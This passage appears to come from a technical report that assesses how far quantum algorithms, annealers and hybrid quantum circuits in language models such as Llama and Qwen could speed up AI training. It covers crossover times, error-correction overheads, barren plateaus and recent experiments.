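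With four inputs, each amplitude starts at ½. If the last input passes, the sign flip gives ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. The reflection turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 1, so after one run of the test, a measurement is certain to return the right input. With more inputs, each round at first adds only about 2/√N to the right input's amplitude. That amplitude comes close to 1 after about (π/4)√N rounds, and further rounds reduce it.

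Amplitude amplification extends this to any procedure that succeeds with probability p. A classical computer has to repeat it about 1/p times. A quantum computer needs about π/(4√p) rounds, each running the procedure once forwards and once in reverse.

No quantum algorithm can search faster than Grover's without using some structure in the problem. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1999) refines an earlier proof of this by Charles Bennett and colleagues. The proof compares the computer's state when input y passes the test with its state when no input passes. These two states must end up clearly different for every y. But a run of the test changes only the part of the superposition on y, and with N inputs a typical y has an amplitude of about 1/√N. Each run therefore moves the two states apart by at most about 2/√N, so telling them apart takes a number of runs proportional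 to √N.

### Where training involves a search

Before a training run, developers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and an architecture, such as the number and width of the layers. Grover's algorithm could search for a combination better than the best so far, repeating the search until it finds none. If one combination in 10,000 is good enough, finding it takes about 79 Grover iterations.

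However, each round requires the quantum computer to carry out a complete training run in superposition. Even a small trial run of 10¹⁸ operations would take about 32,000 years at one operation per microsecond, and the machine would need logical qubits for all the trial model's weights. Developers also avoid blind search, because similar settings usually give similar results and a few trials on small models can therefore rule out most combinations.

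Some networks have discrete weights, and training them can be treated as a search through all possible combinations. If each of d weights is either −1 or 1, there are 2ᵈ combinations, and Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(d/2) rounds. For 80 weights that is almost 10¹² rounds, which would take 27 years at a millisecond each. For 1,000 weights it is about 10¹⁵⁰ rounds. Gradient descent avoids this exponential growth because the gradient shows which way to change each weight. Developers use gradient descent for discrete weights too, by keeping more precise copies of the weights during training and rounding them.

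Exploration in reinforcement learning suits amplitude amplification better. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantum computer can find a solution in about 160 runs of the model, instead of the roughly 10,000 a classical computer needs. But the quantum computer has to run both the model and the automatic checker in superposition. A checker that contacts an outside system, such as a website or a laboratory robot, would act as a measurement and destroy the superposition. The speedup also shrinks as the model improves. At a success rate of 10%, amplification takes about five runs instead of ten.

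### The crossover formula

Whether such a saving is worth having depends on how long each call takes, where a call is one run of the test. Let q be the time for a quantum call and c the time for a classical one. If the quantum computer needs M calls, a quadratic speedup means that the classical computer needs M². With S classical processors sharing the work, the two times are

Quantum: M · q
Classical: M² · c / S

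They are equal when M = S · q/c. Multiplying this by q gives the time at which the quantum computer catches up:

Crossover time = S · q² / c

With q = 1 millisecond and c = 1 nanosecond, the crossover against one processor comes after a million quantum calls, which take 1,000 seconds. Against 100,000 processors, it comes after about three years.

The quantum call time is squared because slower calls delay the crossover in two ways. Each call takes longer, and the problem must be larger before the quantum computer's advantage in the number of calls makes up for its slowness. A machine with calls ten times faster reaches the crossover in a hundredth of the time.

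Each call takes far longer in the reinforcement learning example. Writing 1,000 tokens with a trillion-weight model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a graphics processor running at its peak speed completes in one second. A quantum computer that performed a million arithmetic operations every microsecond would need about 2,000 seconds. The crossover would then come after 46 days against a single graphics processor and after almost 13,000 years against 100,000 of them.

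If the classical computer needs Mᵏ calls instead of M², the same calculation gives a crossover time of

q · (S · q/c)^(1/(k − 1))

For the millisecond and nanosecond calls with 100,000 processors, a cubic speedup (k = 3) reduces the crossover time from three years to about five minutes, and a quartic speedup (k = 4) reduces it to about five seconds.

### Why error correction makes quantum calls slow

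Most estimates assume the surface code, which stores each logical qubit in a square grid of physical qubits. Google's Willow chip used grids up to 7×7, but long computations need grids about 25 to 30 qubits wide. The machine repeatedly measures groups of neighbouring qubits to detect errors. These measurements can be wrong too, so a standard logical gate takes about as many rounds of measurement as the grid is wide. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) puts a round at 1.1 microseconds on current superconducting hardware, so a gate on a grid 25 qubits wide takes about 28 microseconds.

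Ordinary logic also needs Toffoli gates, which compute a classical AND by flipping one bit if two others are both 1. The surface code cannot perform these directly, so a separate part of the machine, called a factory, has to distil a magic state for each gate from many noisier ones. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each Toffoli gate takes about 170 microseconds on a machine with one factory. For trapped-ion machines, which have slower physical gates, the estimate is 17 milliseconds. A conventional chip performs the equivalent operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond.

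Arithmetic takes many such gates. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, count 200 steps for the main part of a 16-bit multiplication. At an optimistic 10 microseconds per step, that part alone takes 2 milliseconds, so a single multiplication would not fit in the one-millisecond call in the example above.

Faster physical qubits may not make logical operations proportionally faster, because conventional processors have to interpret the error measurements as they arrive. McArdle and colleagues warn that a photonic machine with billions of physical operations per second might have to slow down to avoid a backlog. They expect fault-tolerant machines to perform thousands to millions of logical operations per second. A classical processor runs at billions of clock cycles per second, and a graphics processor performs thousands of operations in each cycle.

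### Splitting one search among several machines

Classical searches are usually easy to divide. A hundred processors can each check a hundredth of the N inputs and finish a hundred times sooner than one. If a hundred quantum computers split the inputs the same way, each still needs √(N/100) rounds, so they finish only ten times sooner. Zalka proved that no arrangement of P quantum computers can run a single Grover search more than √P times faster than one, even if the machines share entangled states.

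If each call takes time q on a quantum computer and time c on a classical processor, then in time t the quantum computer can search about (t/q)² inputs and the processor can check t/c. If q is a millisecond and c is a nanosecond, one quantum computer matches about 86 processors when the search has to finish in a day, and about 32,000 when it can run for a year. Matching 100,000 processors within a day would take over 1,100 fault-tolerant quantum computers.

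Partial search, which finds only the block of the list that contains the answer, takes slightly fewer calls than a full search but doesn't remove the penalty. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) covers a straightforward way of dividing a partial search among machines and finds no improvement over the established parallel versions of Grover's algorithm.

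Bitcoin mining is an extreme case of a search with a deadline. Miners look for an input whose hash falls below a target, and someone finds one about every ten minutes. The problem should suit Grover's algorithm better than training does, because the search has no known useful structure and computing a hash takes far less work than running a neural network. But if each machine can complete only a thousandth of the rounds Grover's algorithm requires before the deadline, the search takes about a million machines. Dallaire-Demers (2026), in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining*, estimates that a quantum fleet would need about 10²³ physical qubits and 10²⁵ watts at January 2025 difficulty. The existing network uses about 15 gigawatts. BTQ Technologies, a quantum technology company, funded the research.

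### How large a speedup has to be

Babbush, Neven and colleagues, all at Google, calculated crossover times for a modest fault-tolerant machine. Their most favourable example is an unrealistically simple call with only 100 Toffoli gates, which takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one processor core. Their other example is simulated annealing, a classical optimization method that makes random changes to a solution and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse. For a standard test problem with 512 variables, a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core.

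| Speedup | Classical parallelism | Crossover, simplest call | Crossover, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1,000,000 | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1,000,000 | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row for annealing describes a known algorithm. Babbush and colleagues included the cubic and quartic figures to show how much the degree of speedup matters, and don't expect a quartic speedup for annealing. They conclude that quadratic speedups are unlikely to be useful on early fault-tolerant machines, that cubic ones are uncertain and that quartic ones look promising. Classical parallelism of 1,000 is a modest assumption, since the quantum computer would probably need thousands of conventional cores just for its error correction.

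Hoefler and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, instead assumed a crossover within a million seconds, or about twelve days, and calculated how much work each call could contain. They made very optimistic assumptions about the quantum computer, giving it 10,000 logical qubits that can all perform gates at once and interact with any other qubit. They compared it with a single special-purpose chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. The quantum computer could perform about 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second, compared with 550 trillion for the chip.

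A quadratic speedup allows only 0.2 of a multiplication per call, compared with about 46,000 for a cubic speedup and 2.8 million for a quartic one. Hoefler and colleagues therefore consider at least a cubic speedup necessary, and they list many current quantum approaches to machine learning training among the likely dead ends. A quadratic speedup would allow several thousand operations per call if each operation had to wait for the one before, because the classical chip would then lose most of its parallelism, but they regard that case as extremely unrealistic.

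Even these larger allowances are small for a search involving a language model. A network with only 10 million weights needs about 10 million multiplications to process one token. If every call had to run that network, not even a quartic speedup would be enough by this estimate. Hoefler and colleagues cite a result by Aaronson and others that quantum computers can achieve at most a quartic speedup on a wide class of unstructured problems. A larger speedup needs an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem.

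Opinion among specialists has changed little since. In *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, including Babbush and Troyer, still use the working assumption that a practical advantage will probably require more than a quadratic speedup. The compendium includes linear systems, some structured optimization problems and several problems that involve finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, but has no entry for training neural networks.

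### Newer estimates and better error correction

The most favourable detailed estimate comes from JPMorganChase, in *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025), which studies random 8-SAT. In this puzzle, the solver must set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a long list holds, and each condition involves eight variables. The quantum circuit alternates between two steps. One shifts the phase of each candidate solution according to how many conditions it meets, and the other mixes similar candidates. This raises the amplitudes of good solutions, and amplitude amplification then raises them further.

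The speedup over Sparrow, the fastest classical program tested, grows with the number of layers in the circuit. With 71 layers, the speedup is quadratic, and the crossover takes three years and 152 million physical qubits. With 253 layers, the speedup is cubic, and the crossover takes about 65 hours. With 623 layers, the speedup is quartic, and the crossover takes 15 hours and 74 million qubits. In each case, Sparrow was limited to the power used by the quantum computer's error correction, enough for at most 71 processor cores.

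Omanakuttan and colleagues present this as evidence that quantum computers will be useful for optimization, and they expect similar results for machine learning problems with comparable speedups. But the improvement comes mostly from going beyond a quadratic speedup, as Babbush and colleagues recommended. The quartic result also relies on a trend that earlier researchers observed only in much shallower circuits, and the estimate leaves out routing qubits around the machine.

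They then compared the quartic version with a supercomputer of 725,760 cores. The crossover was about 65 hours with present techniques and under 3 hours assuming smaller magic-state factories, logical operations five times faster and physical error rates ten times lower. If Sparrow could divide its work perfectly among the cores, the first time would rise to about 21 days and the second to about 22 hours.

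Of these improvements, faster logical operations reduce the crossover time most. Smaller magic-state factories save qubits but barely change it. *Magic state cultivation* (Gidney et al., 2024) describes a way to prepare magic states with fewer resources, which might make the factories smaller. Newer error-correcting codes called qLDPC codes also mainly save qubits. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (Zhang, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a scheme in which the number of physical qubits per logical qubit stays constant as the code gets stronger. The time for a logical operation still grows at least in proportion to the code's distance, a measure of how many errors it can withstand.

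McArdle and colleagues describe ways to gain speed by using more qubits or more complicated hardware. Machines that can move qubits around or connect distant ones may need only a few rounds of error measurement per gate instead of 25. By the formula above, Toffoli gates 100 times faster would make a quadratic crossover come 10,000 times sooner. Against a million-fold parallel classical computer, the crossover would then come after 10 days for the simplest call that Babbush and colleagues considered and after 88 years for simulated annealing. Quadratic speedups could become useful for searches with very short calls, but a call that runs even a small neural network takes much longer.

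### Quantum annealing

Quantum annealers, such as those D-Wave sells, avoid the slowdown from error correction because they don't use it. They are built for one kind of problem. Each qubit ends up as +1 or −1, and the user sets which pairs of qubits should match or differ, and how strongly. The machine starts in an easily prepared superposition and gradually turns on the interactions that encode these settings. Measuring the qubits then gives a low-energy arrangement, in which most pairs match or differ as specified. A run takes microseconds.

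In *How to Train Your Dragon*, Zhang and Kamenev (2025) used a D-Wave machine to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 120 hidden neurons and 40 output neurons, four for each digit. The 160 hidden and output neurons were qubits, and the network had about 99,000 weights. To classify an image, the machine finds a low-energy arrangement of the qubits and reads the digit from the output qubits.

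During training, the machine finds low-energy arrangements for an image and compares them with the arrangement that gives the correct digit. The update raises the energy of the wrong arrangements, so they become less likely next time. Earlier versions of this method used one arrangement per update. Zhang and Kamenev averaged over 20, which penalizes several wrong answers at once. After 13 passes through 1,000 training images, a network trained on the machine classified 92 of 100 test images correctly.

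Zhang and Kamenev found that the error rate fell in proportion to 1/(number of epochs)ᶻ. The exponent z was 1.01 for the new method, 0.78 for backpropagation and 0.64 for the annealer with one arrangement per update. Doubling the number of epochs halved the error with the new method and reduced it by about 42% with backpropagation. For a classical network with ten times as many hidden neurons, z was 0.84, and for one with a different neuron function it was 0.56. They estimate that conventional training would need three to four times the resources to match their method over 100 to 500 epochs.

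This comparison counts epochs rather than time or energy, and each epoch on the annealer includes thousands of separate runs. With one arrangement per update, the annealer did worse than backpropagation, so the gain came from using 20. An ordinary computer can also search for low-energy arrangements of 160 neurons, but the classical baselines were all versions of backpropagation, so the experiment did not test whether an ordinary computer would do equally well with the same training rule.

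The result is also difficult to extend to a language model. In the first epoch, using more arrangements per update helped only up to about ten, which Zhang and Kamenev attribute to the ten possible digits. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens. If the number of arrangements had to grow in proportion, a single annealer taking one microsecond per arrangement would need almost 50,000 years for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Developers also train on most of their pretraining text only about once, so faster improvement over hundreds of epochs would be of little use to them.

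Today's quantum annealers are also too small to train frontier models. The largest have close to 10,000 qubits, each directly connected to at most about 20 others. Two neighbouring layers of 16,000 neurons, about as wide as Llama 3's, have 256 million connections between them. Representing those connections would take at least 26 million such qubits. Zhang and Kamenev propose training deep networks by freezing all but two layers at a time and sweeping through the network in both directions. They haven't tested this, and it would still require an annealer large enough for two full layers.

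They also suggest using amplitude amplification to find the few mistakes a nearly trained network still makes, which could double the exponent. But this requires running the annealing process forwards and backwards many times without losing the superposition, which they don't expect D-Wave's machine to be able to do.

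## Quantum circuits as parts of a language model

Most of the methods so far keep an ordinary neural network and use a quantum computer to speed up its training. Other researchers put small quantum circuits into the network itself, next to its layers or in place of some of them. They hope a quantum layer can do the work of a much larger classical one, so the model needs fewer weights. Training would get faster only if the quantum layers were also quick to run and train.

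### How a parameterized quantum circuit works

A parameterized quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, some of which rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle. Some of these angles come from the input data, and the others are trainable, like the weights of a neural network.

The smallest example has one qubit, which starts at 0. One gate rotates it by the input x and another by the trainable parameter θ. The amplitudes are then cos((x + θ)/2) for 0 and sin((x + θ)/2) for 1. If a reading of 0 counts as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1, the average over many runs approaches

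f(x, θ) = cos²((x + θ)/2) − sin²((x + θ)/2) = cos(x + θ)

This average is the circuit's output. With x = 0.5 and θ = 0.3, the exact value is about 0.70, and the average over 8,192 runs is typically within 0.01 of it.

Larger circuits have several qubits and repeat the rotations in layers. Between the layers, two-qubit gates entangle the qubits, so describing each qubit separately cannot account for their joint readings. The output becomes a sum of products of sines and cosines of the rotation angles. An ordinary computer passes the average readings to the next layer of the network, calculates the loss and adjusts the trainable angles by gradient descent.

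For the gradient, it can use the parameter-shift rule. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to θ is −sin(x + θ), which equals

[f(x, θ + π/2) − f(x, θ − π/2)] / 2

Two more averages, one with θ a quarter turn higher and one with θ a quarter turn lower, therefore give the derivative exactly, apart from measurement error. The same rule works for each standard rotation gate in a larger circuit.

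### The cost of a gradient

The rule needs two sets of runs for every parameter. A circuit with M trainable gates also takes about M steps to run, so the time for a full gradient grows with M², whereas with backpropagation it grows only with M.

Amira Abbas and colleagues at Google estimate how long this would take in *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse*. They assume 100 qubits and 10 microseconds per gate, which comes to about a millisecond per parameter for one run. A single gradient for a circuit with fewer than 10,000 parameters could then take up to a day. By the same formula, a gradient for a million parameters would take 32 years. If someone found a quantum method that scaled as well as backpropagation, a single update to a trillion parameters would still take 32 years.

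The parameter-shift rule cannot reuse intermediate results as backpropagation does, because reading them would destroy the quantum state. The randomness of quantum outputs is not the obstacle, because Abbas and colleagues showed that gradients for a comparable classical random process, a Markov chain with adjustable probabilities, can be computed as efficiently as with backpropagation.

One popular shortcut shifts all the parameters at once in random directions and needs only two evaluations, however many parameters there are. But each parameter's estimate then contains noise from the other M − 1, so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. The quantum gradient methods of Gilyén, Arunachalam and Wiebe do better, reducing the total from M² to about M^1.5.

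Nobody has proved that quantum circuits can never match backpropagation on ordinary data. Abbas and colleagues ruled it out in general only when the inputs are unknown quantum states and the machine measures one copy at a time. They also designed a method that measures many copies together while barely disturbing them. With this method, the number of quantum operations grows almost in proportion to M, but a classical computer has to maintain a description of the quantum state throughout, and this description grows exponentially with the number of qubits. With ordinary data, a computer that can store such a description can usually simulate the circuit too. The method looks more useful for quantum states from physical experiments, where samples may be scarce and 20 to 40 qubits may be enough.

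Simulating a quantum circuit also avoids the gradient problem, because the amplitudes are then ordinary numbers in memory and backpropagation works as usual. Researchers who put quantum circuits into language models have so far done the training on classical computers, so they can only use circuits small or simple enough to simulate.

### Barren plateaus and classical simulation

Even with a fast way to calculate gradients, training would fail if the gradients were too small to measure. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues found gradients this small in many large circuits. They called the flat regions barren plateaus, because the loss there is almost the same whichever way the angles change.

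In a circuit of n qubits that behaves like a random one, the output typically differs from its average by about 1/√(2ⁿ). With 50 qubits, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸. Detecting a difference this small by repeated measurement takes about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a microsecond each. Adding ten qubits would make the measurement take about a thousand times longer.

*Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem geometrically. The loss is the overlap between two vectors with 4ⁿ entries each, one describing the input state and the other describing the measurement, traced back through the circuit. In a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for most settings of the angles.

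The known remedies confine the traced-back measurement to a much smaller part of the space. For example, if a circuit has L layers of gates between neighbouring qubits and the machine measures a single qubit at the end, the result can depend on at most 2L qubits, however many the circuit has. If L is small, the gradients stay large enough to measure, but an ordinary computer can also simulate those 2L qubits and ignore the rest.

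Cerezo and colleagues examined the widely used remedies for barren plateaus case by case and found that the structure that prevents the plateaus also makes classical simulation possible. Some of these simulations need initial measurements from a quantum computer, but training can then run without one. A developer may therefore have no reason to train such a circuit on quantum hardware, even if it is trainable.

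They list several exceptions. Their argument covers averages over randomly chosen angles, so a good starting point could still lie in a region that is easy to train but hard to simulate. They constructed one circuit that has no barren plateau and that nobody knows how to simulate, though they call it highly contrived. A simulation whose running time grows as a high power of n may also be too slow to use, in which case a smaller quantum speedup would still be possible. Finally, circuits might work better on large machines than the theory predicts.

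In direct reply, *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (2024) proves that some circuit models are trainable and have no efficient classical substitute. These models are built around a quantum function that is hard to evaluate on a classical computer. Barren plateaus therefore do not rule out a quantum advantage in principle. The proof does not establish whether such functions are useful for real data, and the paper describes an advantage on practically relevant data as the field's main goal.

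### Quantum vision transformers

Quantum vision transformers are image-recognition models in which quantum circuits compute part of the attention. In *Empirical Scaling Laws of Quantum Vision Transformers*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) represent a list of n numbers with n qubits, using only states in which exactly one qubit is 1. All their gates preserve this property. A general state of 25 qubits has 33.5 million amplitudes, but here only 25 of them can be nonzero. Restricting the circuit to this small subspace reduces it to a 25 × 25 matrix, so the researchers could run all their training on an ordinary graphics processor.

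They varied the number of qubits, q, from 5 to 25, the number of transformer layers, ℓ, from 3 to 12, and the number of training images, D, from 5,000 to 30,000. The loss after 200 epochs roughly followed the formula

L = L∞ + A·q^(−0.50) + B·ℓ^(−0.46) + C·D^(−0.45)

where L∞, A, B and C are fitted constants. Doubling any one of the three reduces its own term by a little under 30%. The formula resembles the scaling laws that AI developers use to plan conventional training runs. In part of the range that Li and colleagues tested, it implies that a model with more qubits can reach the same loss with fewer classical parameters.

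However, the number of qubits in this design is also the width of the whole network, and the number of classical parameters in each layer grows with roughly the square of that width. Classical transformers also improve as they get wider, so the fit cannot separate the benefit of more qubits from the benefit of a wider network. The models are also tiny, with about 5,000 classical parameters per layer at 25 qubits. Li and colleagues present the formula as a summary of their own experiments, not as a general law.

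### Small circuits inside language models

*Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 small classification datasets. Standard classical methods did better overall, without special tuning. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left it just as accurate or made it more accurate, which suggests that whatever the circuits contributed on these tasks did not depend on quantum effects. It is also unclear whether quantum effects contribute anything in the more recent experiments that put quantum circuits inside language models.

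*Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation* (Kong, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained from scratch with simulated quantum circuits inside it. The researchers removed the matrices that produce the attention queries. In place of each, a small classical layer compresses 1,024 numbers to 20, a 10-qubit circuit turns these into 10 averages, and another classical layer expands them to 1,024 again. This reduced the number of weights from 149 million to 133 million. Judging from examples, the researchers found that the model still produced mostly coherent Chinese text.

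They compared it with the full-size classical model. Compressing the numbers to 20 and expanding them again would remove nearly as many weights without a quantum circuit in the middle, so the reduction is not evidence that the circuit helps. In a smaller version with 8 million weights, training failed when they replaced all four attention matrices or all three matrices of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

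The training ran on eight graphics processors. On quantum hardware, computing each gradient would require two circuit evaluations per quantum parameter, for every token and every layer. With at least 60 parameters per circuit, 16 layers and batches of up to 16,384 tokens, one update could require over 30 million evaluations, each averaged over many runs. Training this small model took 27,585 updates.

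### Adapters in Llama

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has run parts of much larger models on real quantum hardware. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They left its weights unchanged and added an adapter, a small trainable module, in front of one weight matrix.

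The adapter divides the 4,096 numbers entering that matrix into 1,024 groups of four. For each group, the quantum processor encodes the four numbers as the amplitudes of two qubits, applies a gate that rotates this list of four numbers, and measures the result 8,192 times. The measurements give the sizes of the new amplitudes but not their signs, so the software reuses the signs of the inputs. Each rotation has six adjustable parameters, so the whole adapter has 6,144.

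With the adapter, the model's perplexity on text from Wikipedia fell by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 8.9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about nine words. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the model scored 69.5% with the adapter and 69.3% without it. Aizpurua and colleagues also point to two exam questions that the model gets right more often with the adapter, but two selected questions are weak evidence when the overall score is almost the same. With adapters in 192 places, perplexity fell by 5.45%, but results on reasoning tests got worse.

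Some or all of the improvement may come from extra training. Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter on a 2-billion-token mixture, 22% of it from Wikipedia, but compared it with the original Llama, which received no further training. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered perplexity by 3.3%, although it had 16.8 million parameters. They argue that their adapter performs well for its size against standard classical adapters, but they compare them only indirectly.

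Live Science's headline, *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*, is wrong about how the model was trained. In the article, Borja Aizpurua says that his team trains the adapter classically and then implements it on quantum hardware. Multiverse Computing's own announcement, *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026), describes the quantum run as inference, meaning that the finished model was generating text.

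The perplexity figures come from classical computation, because measuring perplexity on the quantum processor would have taken too long. IBM's 156-qubit machine took 3 minutes and 6 seconds to process the adapter for one token, and a complete answer took 4 hours and 24 minutes. An ordinary processor can perform the adapter's rotations for one token, about 16,000 multiplications, in well under a millisecond. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that their two-qubit circuits are easy to simulate and claim no computational advantage.

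Their case for quantum hardware depends on larger circuits. An arbitrary rotation of 1,024 numbers has about 524,000 parameters, while a ten-qubit circuit with 200 layers acts on 1,024 amplitudes with only about 2,000. But such a circuit can produce only a small fraction of the possible rotations. At ten qubits, a classical program could also save just as much memory by storing the same 2,000 angles and simulating the circuit.

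Current hardware is also too noisy for much larger blocks. In simulations with SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights before compression, realistic noise hardly affected two-qubit blocks. With three-qubit blocks, perplexity rose 35-fold, because an arbitrary three-qubit rotation takes 233 gates on IBM's processor. With four-qubit blocks, the model output random tokens. Approximate circuits with fewer gates might make three- or four-qubit blocks workable, but a classical computer can easily simulate blocks that small.

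### Replacing whole blocks of Qwen

A later experiment replaced entire transformer blocks, each of which contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) replaced eight consecutive blocks of Qwen3-30B with a single quantum module of 145,281 trainable parameters. The original model has 48 blocks and about 30 billion weights. The replacement removed 16.3% of those weights and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.9%, from 8.672 to 8.748.

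The module first mixes its 2,048 inputs with a simple classical transformation and divides them among 32 separate circuits, 64 to each. Each circuit has eight qubits and four layers, and each layer uses two of the inputs as rotation angles on every qubit. After the last layer, the machine measures 64 different averages, and a trainable matrix combines them into 64 outputs. These readout matrices contain 90% of the module's parameters. The adjustable gates inside the circuits have only 1,920, not counting the numbers that scale and shift the inputs.

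The eight blocks came from the middle of the network, where the model loses little if a block is missing. Deleting them without any replacement would save the same 16.3% of the weights. For replacements of this kind, the classical mixing steps alone came within 1% to 3% of the full module's perplexity. Amoussou and colleagues therefore tested the module's parts on a more important block near the start of the network. The table shows the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text:

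| What takes the block's place | Perplexity | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The original block | 8.67 | None |
| Nothing | 11.94 | None |
| Classical mixing steps only | 12.79 | 3 |
| Full quantum module | 9.31 | 3 |
| Quantum module without entangling gates | 9.00 | 2 |
| Quantum module with its angles frozen at small starting values | 9.04 | 1 |
| Quantum module with its angles frozen at random values | 9.08 | 1 |
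| Classical network with about as many parameters | 9.01 | 3 |

Perplexity is far worse with only the mixing steps, so the full module clearly helps. But it worked at least as well when its circuits had no entanglement or were left untrained. Without entanglement, each qubit evolves separately, and a classical computer can calculate its output with a few sines and cosines. Untrained circuits turn the inputs into a fixed set of non-linear functions, which the trainable readout learns to combine. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having enough non-linear functions and a good readout, neither of which requires a quantum computer.

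Amoussou and colleagues ran these controls on one block, not on the eight-block replacement, and ran two of the three only once. They take the results as a reason not to credit the benefit to trained, entangled circuits, and they do not rank the variants. The comparison with the classical network is firmer. The classical network had 3% to 7% lower perplexity than the quantum module in all the single-block tests, and it also did better in the eight-block replacement.

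The experiment also shows that extra training can improve a model without a quantum circuit. When the researchers replaced one of the unimportant middle blocks with only the classical mixing steps, perplexity fell from 8.672 to 8.315, a larger relative gain than the quantum adapter achieved in Llama. They attribute this to the block's low importance and the replacement's additional training.

As in the Llama experiment, the quantum hardware ran only a finished model. The 32 circuits for one token did not fit on IBM's 156-qubit processor at once, so the researchers ran them in three groups, each taking about a minute and a half. At that speed, measuring perplexity on the Wikipedia test set would take around three years. In a simple simulation, hardware noise made the eight-block version's perplexity 6.4% worse, leaving it only 1.4% better than with the blocks deleted.

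The method does not shorten pretraining either, because the module first learns to imitate blocks of a fully trained model and only then trains on predicting text. The method might make a finished model smaller, but the classical network of the same size does this slightly better. Using more modules does not solve the problem. Each module processes one token at a time, so replacing a block with one also removes the attention that lets tokens exchange information. When the researchers replaced 16 scattered blocks with separate modules, perplexity rose to 149.

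### What shallow quantum circuits can do that some language models cannot

The best theoretical argument for putting quantum circuits into language models is that the circuits can do some things in very few steps. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) proves two such results. It compares quantum circuits with mathematical models of language models, and its proofs do not depend on unproven assumptions about classical computers.

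One result concerns chains of lookups. The input contains a starting position and several tables. The entry at that position in the first table gives a position in the second, and so on until the last table gives the answer. A transformer has to move this information between tokens through attention, and each layer can carry only a limited number of bits. This capacity, called width in the proof, is the number of attention heads times the embedding dimension times the number of bits per number. Chen, Peng and Wu showed earlier that a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length n for this task.

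A quantum circuit can solve a version of this problem with a depth proportional to log log n, followed by a single classical AND gate over many bits. For a million inputs, log log n is about 4. Quantum gates cannot send one input to many places at once as classical wires can, so Arunachalam and colleagues changed the problem so that the input contains many copies of the positions and tables, and the answer is zero if the copies disagree. They showed that this version is still hard for transformers.

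The other result is about diffusion language models, which start with blank tokens and fill them in over several rounds. Arunachalam and colleagues describe a distribution of random bits that a quantum circuit of fixed depth can generate exactly. A diffusion model with a fixed number of rounds and simple processing in each round cannot come close to it, even if the model can revise some tokens or use some extra working space, as long as both grow more slowly than the length of the text.

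These limits apply to particular designs, not to classical computing in general. An ordinary program solves the original lookup problem with one memory access per table. The transformer proof covers only models that produce the answer directly, but a language model could write down each position before looking up the next. The required width also does not look restrictive at present sizes. The largest version of Llama 3 has 128 attention heads, an embedding dimension of 16,384 and 16-bit numbers, which multiply to a width of about 34 million. It accepts inputs of around 128,000 tokens, so a bound that grows as a small power of n does not constrain it.

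Arunachalam and colleagues call their tasks "deliberately complexity-theoretic", and nobody has shown that predicting text depends on problems of this kind. Models can already work through the chains of lookups in multi-step reasoning by writing out the steps. The proofs also establish only what a circuit can compute with gates already chosen. They do not provide a way to learn the gates from data, so a model using such circuits would still face the heavy gradient computation and barren plateaus of other quantum networks.

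## How much of the training pipeline could be accelerated

Even a working quantum speedup would help an AI developer only in proportion to the computing it replaced. Large AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than the training run that produces a released model, so speeding up that run would leave most of their computing use unchanged.

### Where the computing goes

Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI, an AI research institute, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final training runs, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video generator is excluded.

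The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training examples that a model or simulation generates) and models the companies never released. Denain and Wu do not break it down further, and companies rarely disclose such details.

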